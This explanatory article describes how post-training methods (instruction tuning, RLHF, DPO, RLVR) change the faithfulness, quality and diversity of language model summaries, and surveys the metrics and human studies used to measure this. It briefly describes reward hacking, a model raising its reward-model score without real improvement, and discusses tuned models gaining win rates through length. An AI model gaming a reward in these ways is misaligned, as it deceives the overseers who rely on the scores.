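# How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change the faithfulness and quality of language model outputs

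## Training stages and the qualities of output at issue

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Developers turn one into an assistant such as ChatGPT in two broad phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts a very large body of text well, and the result is a *base model*. Everything they do after that is *post-training*. Its two oldest parts are instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements about which response is better. Both change how a model responds to a request. Researchers have studied in several ways whether these methods also change how accurately the model's outputs report a source, how well the outputs read and how much they vary.

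Summarisation is the usual test case, because the source text is there to check against. A short invented article will serve as an example throughout:

The council in Norbeck voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs from 3 March. Engineers found rust in two of its supports in January. The council expects the work to take six weeks and cost £400,000. Buses will use the ring road in the meantime. The bridge opened in 1931.

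### What a base model does with a request

Suppose someone gives a base model this article, followed by the line "Summarise the article above." The model computes what would plausibly come next on a page containing that text, because nothing in pretraining marks the line as a request. It might produce a summary, another paragraph of news about the bridge, or a second exercise such as "Now write a headline", since pages that set one exercise often set several. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) similarly explains that base models respond to questions with more questions because their training data may contain lists of them. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also describe base models repeating the question, adding related background, and answering in a form that people find incoherent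 or unhelpful.

Published samples show base models continuing a prompt instead of following its instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. Given a news passage about American unemployment claims and asked for two bullet points, GPT-3 continued the story, adding statistics and a quotation from an economist that were not in the passage. Another prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word, and GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same instruction. When asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, it wrote the recipe's next step. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) includes a similar case from the smaller GPT-2. Instead of summarising a Reddit post about a television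 series, the model continued in the voice of the post and began a list of favourite episodes.

The unemployment example shows why base and tuned models are hard to compare. The output is full of fabrication if judged as a summary, but unremarkable as the next paragraph of a news story, so a rater who gives it a low score is partly penalizing it for not being a summary. Researchers therefore often help the base model with its prompt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put examples of high-quality summaries before the post so that the natural continuation would be another summary. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 both with and without a prefix of this kind. How much help the base model had is worth checking in every such study.

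Some notation makes the later stages easier to state. Write $x$ for the prompt (here the article and the request) and $y$ for the output. A model $\pi$ produces $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Each stage of post-training is a different way of changing these probabilities.

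### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, uses the same training method as pretraining but on different text. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and training raises the probability of that response, token by token. For the bridge article, an example would contain the article, the request and a summary that someone had written. Formatting markers show where the user's text ends and the reply begins. The model still completes text, but the most likely completion of a request is now a reply.

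Early instruction tuning reused existing datasets. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets and trained FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on the mixture. A month later Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built a similar model, T0, with templates from 36 volunteer contributors. Both groups included templates that reversed a task. Some T0 templates asked the model to write a document from its summary, which requires adding material that the summary lacks, so instruction data does not uniformly teach a model to stay within its source.

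For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write responses to prompts. The instruction-tuning set contained about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

This kind of training only raises the likelihood of human text, so, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, it does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between synonyms. If the human summary says that a bridge will "close" for "six weeks", the objective penalizes the model for placing probability on "shut" and for placing it on "six months", with no term to mark the second as worse. It also rewards the model for imitating every example in the training set, including the poor ones.

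### Preference pairs

Preference training uses human judgements instead of example answers. People read two or more outputs for the same prompt and say which is best, which is often easier than writing a good one. Researchers had already used such judgements to train agents in simulated environments and video games, and Ziegler and colleagues applied them to pretrained language models in 2019. They asked people to choose among four outputs because people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ items contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

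The instructions given to raters matter as much as the format. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. In both cases, a comparison combines everything the rater considered into a single preference. If a rater prefers the more detailed of two summaries of the bridge article without noticing that one of the details is invented, the dataset records that summary as the better one.

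### The reward model

Reinforcement learning requires ratings for far more outputs than people can read. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used two million outputs in a training run. Developers therefore train a *reward model* to predict the raters' choices, and use its predictions in place of human ratings. In the summarisation and InstructGPT work, the reward model began as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with a new final layer that produces a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters.

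To connect these numbers with choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of human comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, $y_w$ is the output the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss for that pair is about 0.69. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower,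 the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's, most strongly for pairs currently ranked in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two summaries, so the reward scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. The loss also does not determine how a summary of one article should score against a summary of another, because both summaries in a pair always answer the same prompt. It has no separate term for accuracy, so an unsupported claim lowers the reward only to the extent that raters marked such claims down and the reward model learned to detect them.

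### Optimising against the reward model

In the last step of RLHF, the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. In each cycle, the model generates a response and the reward model gives the complete response a single score. PPO then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse, limiting how much one update can change these probabilities. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected score.

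Left to itself, this procedure would exploit any flaw in the reward model, a failure known as *reward hacking*: the score goes up without the improvement that it is meant to measure. The standard safeguard is to subtract a penalty, so that the quantity the model maximises is

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to the output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen *reference model* gives to the same output. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. If $\beta = 0.1$ and a summary has become 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3. The shift is worthwhile only if it brings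 at least that much extra reward. Averaged over the model's outputs, the log ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call the penalty a *KL penalty*.

Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages the new model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores can be trusted to some extent. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, not faithfulness to the source text. If the reference model tends to add unsupported details to its summaries, the penalty also keeps the new model close to that tendency.

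The choice of reference model has varied. Ziegler and colleagues, who adopted the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, usually measured it against the pretrained model in their summarisation experiments, while Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team used the instruction-tuned model. The InstructGPT team also mixed in some next-word training on pretraining text during this step to limit declines in performance on other tasks. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the version trained with that mixture.

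### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF in this form requires several large networks and a great deal of text generation during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, in which an output's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two outputs for one prompt, that extra term cancels. The log ratio can therefore take the place of $r_\theta$ in the reward-model loss:

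$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are as defined above. Minimising this loss makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The adjustments are largest where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps generating new outputs and scoring them. DPO trains the model on whatever preferences the pairs contain, including any preference for invented detail.

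### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The newest common stage does not use preferences. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training that gives a fixed reward when a program confirms that an output is correct, and none otherwise. RLVR works well for mathematics problems with known answers and for instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs". It works poorly for summaries, because a few lines of code can confirm that a summary of the bridge article has two sentences, but no comparably simple check can confirm that everything in those sentences comes from the article. When developers apply RLVR to mathematics, the reward does not measure the faithfulness of summaries, so any change in it is a side effect.

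Tülu 3 used instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, and drew its DPO pairs from synthetic preference data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) followed the same order for a family of models with public data and checkpoints (copies saved during training). Recent recipes also have more branches than the textbook sequence. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, the version for direct answers was fine-tuned on long worked reasoning before going through its own instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. Another variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RLVR.

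Base models have changed as well. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3 Base's training to prepare it for the stages that follow. It is still a base model in that it has only learned to predict text, but some of that text consists of requests and replies. Comparing base and tuned models from 2025 therefore captures less of the effect of instruction data than the same comparison would have with GPT-3.

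### Faithfulness, factuality, coherence, coverage and diversity

Here are four possible summaries of the bridge article. In this example, everything in the article is true, and no resident of Norbeck has complained about the bridge.

- **A.** Norbeck will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 March for repairs to rusted supports, which the council expects to take six weeks.
- **B.** After complaints from residents, Norbeck will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 March for repairs that the council expects to take six weeks.
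- **C.** Norbeck will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 March to repair rusted supports. Rust forms when iron reacts with water and oxygen.
- **D.** The Mill Street bridge opened in 1931, and in January engineers found rust in two of its supports.

| Summary | Faithful to the article? | True of the world? | Coherent? | Covers the main point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No: adds the complaints | No | Yes | Yes |
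| C | Not on a strict reading: adds the chemistry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes, claim by claim | Yes | Yes | No: omits the closure |

*Faithfulness* means that an output matches its source, without adding, dropping or altering claims in a way that misleads. *Factuality* means that the output's claims are true, whether or not they match the source. The two differ in Summary C, and they would also differ if the article contained a mistake. If the bridge had opened in 1913, a summary that repeated the article's date of 1931 would be faithful but false, and one that corrected the date without saying so would be true but unfaithful. Scoring methods differ in how they treat harmless additions like the one in C. A reader who knows some chemistry may not mind the addition, but someone who relies on the summary to learn what the council announced has more reason to object.

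The word *hallucination* is used for both kinds of failure. Closed-domain hallucination is content that the source does not support, and open-domain hallucination is content that is false. The InstructGPT study measured closed-domain hallucination on tasks such as summarisation, but reported the result as evidence about truthfulness, which it defined as whether statements about the world are true. By that measure, summary C could count as untruthful even though every statement in it is true.

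*Coherence* is how well an output reads as connected text on its own. All four summaries are coherent. A summary that read "It will cost £400,000. Rust in two of them. Buses, ring road" would not be, although the article supports every fragment. *Coverage* is how much of the source's important content the output includes. Some studies rate relevance, a related quality, instead. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score coverage, coherence and "accuracy" separately. They defined accuracy as the degree to which the summary's statements also appear in the post, which is close to faithfulness as defined here.

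Coverage and faithfulness overlap when an omission misleads. Summary D leaves out the main point but does not mislead readers about what the article says. The summary "The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge" is closer to the main point but arguably less faithful, because it omits "for repairs" and many readers would assume the closure is permanent.

*Output diversity* is how much several responses to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or claims. Ten summaries that all made the claims of summary A in different phrasings would be diverse only in wording. A set that included A, B and D would also differ in its claims, partly because one of those summaries is wrong. More diversity is therefore not automatically better for summaries, and less may mean that a model reliably gets the article right or that it makes the same mistake every time.

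Researchers also call a model's written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the model reached its answer. This sense is different from faithfulness to a source text.

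## How faithfulness, quality and diversity are measured

Researchers check automatic scores against human judgements, which usually take one of two forms. In a comparison, a rater picks the better of two summaries, and a model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins. On a rating scale, the rater scores one summary at a time. Stiennon and colleagues measured win rates against the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and also had raters score individual qualities and the summary overall from 1 to 7. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had three raters judge each summary as faithful or not and score its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

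A win rate depends on which summaries a model's outputs are compared with. CNN/DailyMail, a standard news dataset, uses the bullet points that accompanied each article online as its reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the article's first three sentences to those references, so the references are a weak standard of comparison. A win rate also depends on who the raters are. When Zhang and colleagues compared summaries from an InstructGPT model with summaries by freelance writers, the raters split evenly overall, but their agreement was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual raters had stable but differing preferences, so the even split is weak evidence that the two sets were equally good.

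Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0, although the average of its sentence scores is 0.67. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human verdicts are closer to the strict rule or to the average, using five language models to judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. They then reread sentences that all five models had marked unfaithful in summaries that people had passed. Between 50% and 89% of those sentences were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark, though each sample had fewer than 30 sentences. An automatic score can therefore agree well with people partly because it is as lenient as they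 are.

### Word overlap: ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 as a cheap substitute for human ratings. It counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the summary has $m$ and the reference has $n$, then

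$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the summary that matches the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that the summary recovers, and $F$ combines the two.

The calculation does not use the source article, so an unfaithful summary can score higher than a faithful one. Suppose the reference for the Norbeck article is "The Mill Street bridge will close for six weeks from 3 March", and a model writes "The Mill Street bridge will close for six months from 3 March". Both have 12 words and they share 11 in order, so $P$, $R$ and $F$ are all 11/12, or 0.92, even though the summary gets the length of the closure badly wrong. "Norbeck is shutting a bridge to mend it" is faithful, but it shares only the word "bridge" with the reference, so its precision is 1/8, its recall is 1/12 and its $F$ score is 0.10.

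How well ROUGE works depends heavily on the references. In their 2023 news study, Zhang and colleagues ranked summarisation systems by ROUGE-L and by human ratings, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For faithfulness, tau was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.27 on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles. If there are no ties, the rankings agreed on the order of about 77% of pairs of systems on CNN/DailyMail and 37% on XSum. XSum uses the opening sentence of each article as the reference and removes it from the article, so the reference can contain facts that the remaining text lacks. Raters judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful, compared with 84% for CNN/DailyMail. A system can therefore raise its ROUGE score on XSum by adding the kind of detail that the article does not support. When Zhang and colleagues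 substituted references by freelance writers, the correlation on XSum became much more positive.

Better references may not be enough to make ROUGE reliable once models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from their human-feedback model. When they used ROUGE to pick the best of several candidate summaries, quality peaked with fewer candidates and at a lower level than when they used a reward model.

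Comparing the summary with the source instead of a reference does not solve the problem either. *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reported that ROUGE-2 against the source correlated with faithfulness ratings at 0.33 on one set of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.01 on the corresponding XSum set. XSum summaries reword the article more, so word overlap is a weaker sign of their accuracy.

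### Sentence-level entailment

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts to detect unfaithful summaries this way did poorly. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed the poor results to researchers giving whole documents to models that had learned from pairs of single sentences. *SummaC* splits both source and summary into sentences, scores every source-summary sentence pair, and combines the results. The simplest method takes each summary sentence's highest entailment score with any source sentence, then averages these scores over the summary.

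"The Mill Street bridge will close for six months from 3 March" forms five pairs, one with each sentence of the article. The first sentence supports the closure and the date but gives no duration. The third gives six weeks, which conflicts with six months, and the other three are irrelevant. No sentence supports the whole claim, so an accurate entailment model would score it near 0, whereas ROUGE-L gave it 0.92. "Norbeck is shutting a bridge to mend it" follows from the article's first sentence and would score near 1, whereas ROUGE-L gave it 0.10.

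Comparing sentence pairs fails in a different way when a summary condenses several sentences of the source. Summary A in the previous section is faithful, but it draws on three sentences of the article, none of which supports it alone. *Faithful by Design* (2026), which evaluated summaries of clinical trials, used the whole trial record as the premise and reported the share of summary sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. The model can then combine facts from different parts of the record, but it has to handle the long premises that SummaC was designed to avoid.

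Researchers usually report the reliability of such detectors as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector catches and the share of faithful summaries that it passes. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used a CNN/DailyMail test set in which 89.8% of summaries were faithful. A detector that passed everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 89.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. SummaC's best version averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy over six datasets. Its scores in Jia and colleagues' breakdown range from 62.7% to 89.5%, so the average is a poor guide to its performance on new material.

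### Checking claim by claim

A sentence can contain several claims, some supported and some not. Claim-level methods use a language model to split the output into short claims and then check each one against the source. The score, which *HalluScan* (2026) gives as a formula, is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

Summary B, which includes invented complaints from residents, can be split into five claims: the closure, its date, its purpose, its expected length and the complaints. The article supports all but the complaints, so the summary scores 0.80. If the closure, date and purpose count as one claim, the article supports two claims out of three and the same summary scores 0.67. Scores from different splitters are therefore not directly comparable, and real models differ this much in how many claims they extract. In *A Red Teaming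 Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma-27b extracted 14.

That framework took claims from the article and looked for them in the summary, rather than the reverse, so it measured coverage more than faithfulness. HalluScan tells its judge to use general knowledge as well as the supplied text, so the added sentence about rust chemistry in summary C could pass, although a researcher studying closed-domain hallucination would want it to fail.

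### Language models as judges

The most flexible method is to give a language model the source, the summary and a question. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain their judgement and then copy out the first unsupported phrase, or write "none". Both models matched the human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries in two older datasets. But 81.6% of the summaries in the larger dataset were faithful, so labelling every summary faithful would have scored within about 7 percentage points of the better model.

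Some of the disagreements came from errors in the labels. When both models contradicted the original label, two reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. The reviewers were on the research team and could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

Summaries by recent models are harder to check. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 660 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists, marked suspect phrases as unwanted, benign (unsupported by the article but true or reasonable) or questionable, and left the rest as consistent. Agreement could be as low as zero in the first round, and it rose substantially only after the annotators discussed their differences. The best of 12 detectors, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. Bao and colleagues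 deliberately chose articles on which popular detectors disagreed, so this figure understates how well detectors do on ordinary summaries.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025) tested hallucination detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets. They left out benign and questionable cases, which makes their FaithBench test easier than the original. The table gives each system's balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries. The first two systems are small models trained to detect hallucinations, and the last two are general models given the same instructions.

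| System | AggreFact (older summarisers) | RAGTruth (GPT-4, Llama 2 and others) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

HHEM was used to help select the FaithBench articles, which puts it at a disadvantage in the last column. Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's FaithBench score to 66.7% and improved the other small detectors' scores too, but made little difference to GPT-4o's.

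Giving the judge examples helped more. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article with human annotations before it assesses the tenth. With o3-mini-high as judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84%. The judge still passed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had marked unwanted, and the method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found a similar benefit in fact-checking, where a few worked examples improved 11 of 12 models.

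Detector errors affect model rankings. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, Vectara's public hallucination leaderboard, which uses HHEM, ranked 16 in the opposite order from the human annotations, while FaithJudge reversed six. Small differences between models on an automatic leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

A newer test shows that specialised detectors transfer poorly between datasets. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported with the share of unsupported sentences that get flagged. A detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.85 on that dataset's summaries but 0.35 on FaithBench. GPT-5-mini with reasoning did best on FaithBench, at 0.49. Across all the datasets tested, it missed about a quarter of the phrases that people had marked, and a second model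 classified 64% of those misses as mistakes in the human labels. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, but if they are roughly right, a stronger detector could be more accurate than its score suggests.

### Scores for diversity

To measure diversity, researchers sample several outputs for one prompt and compare them. The simplest score is the number of *distinct n-grams* divided by the total number of n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. For single words ($n = 1$), "The bridge will close for six weeks" and "The bridge will shut for six weeks" score 0.57, because 8 of their 14 words are different. The score is also 0.57 if the second sentence is "The bridge will close for six months", so it does not distinguish a synonym from a changed fact.

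It also tends to fall as outputs get longer, because long texts repeat common words. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used a version that corrects for this:

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ is the total number of n-grams and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the average number of different items in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary.

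*Embedding distance* is meant to measure how much outputs differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each output into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of outputs.

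The *Vendi score* turns the same cosines into an effective number of different outputs. For $K$ outputs, it puts the cosines into a $K \times K$ table, divides by $K$ and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1 and show how evenly the outputs spread over independent directions. Then

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 when all the outputs are identical and $K$ when every pair of embeddings is at right angles. Two outputs with a cosine of 0.8 have an embedding distance of 0.2. Their eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which give a Vendi score of 1.38, so they count as about 1.4 different outputs. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the two scores are computed from the same inputs, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

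Diversity scores for wording and meaning can move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for a base model to 0.80 for a reasoning-tuned version, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by the n-gram score alone, tuning would seem to have made the stories more varied. Neither score is designed to detect contradictions, so the same study added one based on entailment, which exceeds 1 when outputs contradict each other more than they support each other. For summaries, this score comes closest to measuring diversity of claims.

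### Length, copying and refusals

Length affects nearly every score. Stiennon and colleagues' tuned models wrote longer summaries than the references, and controlling for length cut their win rate by about five percentage points. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that faithfulness fell as summaries got longer, and that very short ones scored well but told the reader little. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error and one with 20 claims has about a 33% chance, even though an average of 98% of claims are supported in both cases. Adding five supported claims to summary B would raise its score from 0.80 to 0.90 without removing the invented complaints.

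A model can also easily score high on faithfulness by copying, since repeating the article verbatim adds nothing to it. In the comparison with freelance writers, 92% of the words in the InstructGPT model's summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 81% for the writers. The model's copied passages averaged 12.1 words, and the writers' averaged 2.07. Raters judged 98% of the model's summaries faithful and 93% of the writers'. Some of that small gap may be due to copying rather than better understanding, so studies of post-training need to report how much each model copies.

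A refusal contains no claims about the article, so the claim-level formula divides zero by zero and researchers have to choose how to count it. Suppose a model refuses to summarize 10 of 100 articles and hallucinates in 9 of the other 90. Its hallucination rate is 9% if refusals count as faithful, 10% if they are left out and 19% if they count as failures. Vectara's original leaderboard tracks refusals separately by counting responses of five words or fewer, which would miss longer refusals. The FaithJudge leaderboard counts invalid responses as hallucinations. Refusals also distort diversity scores, because 16 near-identical apologies score as very low diversity.

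Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by choosing sources that no model would refuse to summarise, but their benchmarks then miss some failures. Vectara excluded articles with objectionable or explicit content from its leaderboard for this reason, and FaithBench draws its articles from the same collection. Post-training often teaches models to handle such material cautiously. A model that summarises council news accurately but leaves the violence out of a report of an assault could do well on both benchmarks.

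## Human comparisons of tuned models with base models

Much of the early evidence that post-training improves outputs comes from studies in which people judged the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, Ouyang and colleagues for responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues for news summaries by ten models in 2023. Raters favoured the tuned models in all three studies. The size of the advantage depends heavily on how much help the base model got with its prompt, and the advantage in faithfulness disappeared on one set of news articles when the base model had that help.

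### Reddit summaries: imitation against human feedback

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned base models to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, which amounts to instruction tuning on a single task. They then trained some of these supervised models further with RLHF. Raters compared summaries from both kinds of model with the users' summaries.

The RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. With 6.7 billion parameters, the RLHF model won about 70%. Two raters judging the same pair agreed only 73% of the time. Random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, however, so it more likely reduced the measured difference than created it.

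Part of the RLHF models' lead came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, according to OpenAI's post on the work, and the RLHF models came to write the longest ones the task allowed. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that predicted a rater's choice from which models had written the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

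In the separate ratings from 1 to 7, the RLHF models scored higher than the supervised ones on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. Coherence had little room to improve because every model scored high on it. For overall quality, 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries got a 7, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the Reddit users whose summaries the supervised model was trained to imitate.

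One short post illustrates the gain in coverage. A young man asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. The supervised model's summary mentions the beach, the request for advice and that he met the girl a few days ago. The RLHF model's summary leaves out how they met, but adds that the date is tomorrow, that they are cycling and that he is nervous and excited. The post supports all of these details. The man's own summary describes him as "terrified", which is stronger than anything in the post.

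A top overall score did not guarantee faithfulness, though. On the accuracy scale, a summary could score no higher than 5 if it made any claim that wasn't in the post, however small, and a substantial one meant a 4. The overall scale had no such limit, and across models, overall scores closely followed coverage scores. Stiennon and colleagues illustrated the tension between accuracy and coverage with two summaries of a post by a woman planning her wedding, who worries that trying on dresses will make her cry about her absent mother. One summary says, inaccurately, that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but misses most of what the post is about. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

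Stiennon and colleagues then gave the models news articles from CNN/DailyMail to summarize. The Reddit-trained models had no further training for this task, while the base model saw example summaries in its prompt. The table gives average overall quality ratings for the 6.7-billion-parameter models and two human-written alternatives.

| Summaries by | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
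|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised model, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The supervised Reddit model did slightly worse than the base model, so learning to imitate Reddit summaries did not carry over to news at this size. RLHF carried over much better. Length again explains part of this: within each Reddit-trained model's output, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 to 0.87 points higher. At those rates, the RLHF model's extra 48 characters would account for between a fifth and a half of its 0.84-point lead over the supervised model. In its post, OpenAI also rated the RLHF model above the reference summaries after adjusting for length. That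 claim is weaker because the model wrote few summaries nearly as long as the references, so the adjustment has to extrapolate.

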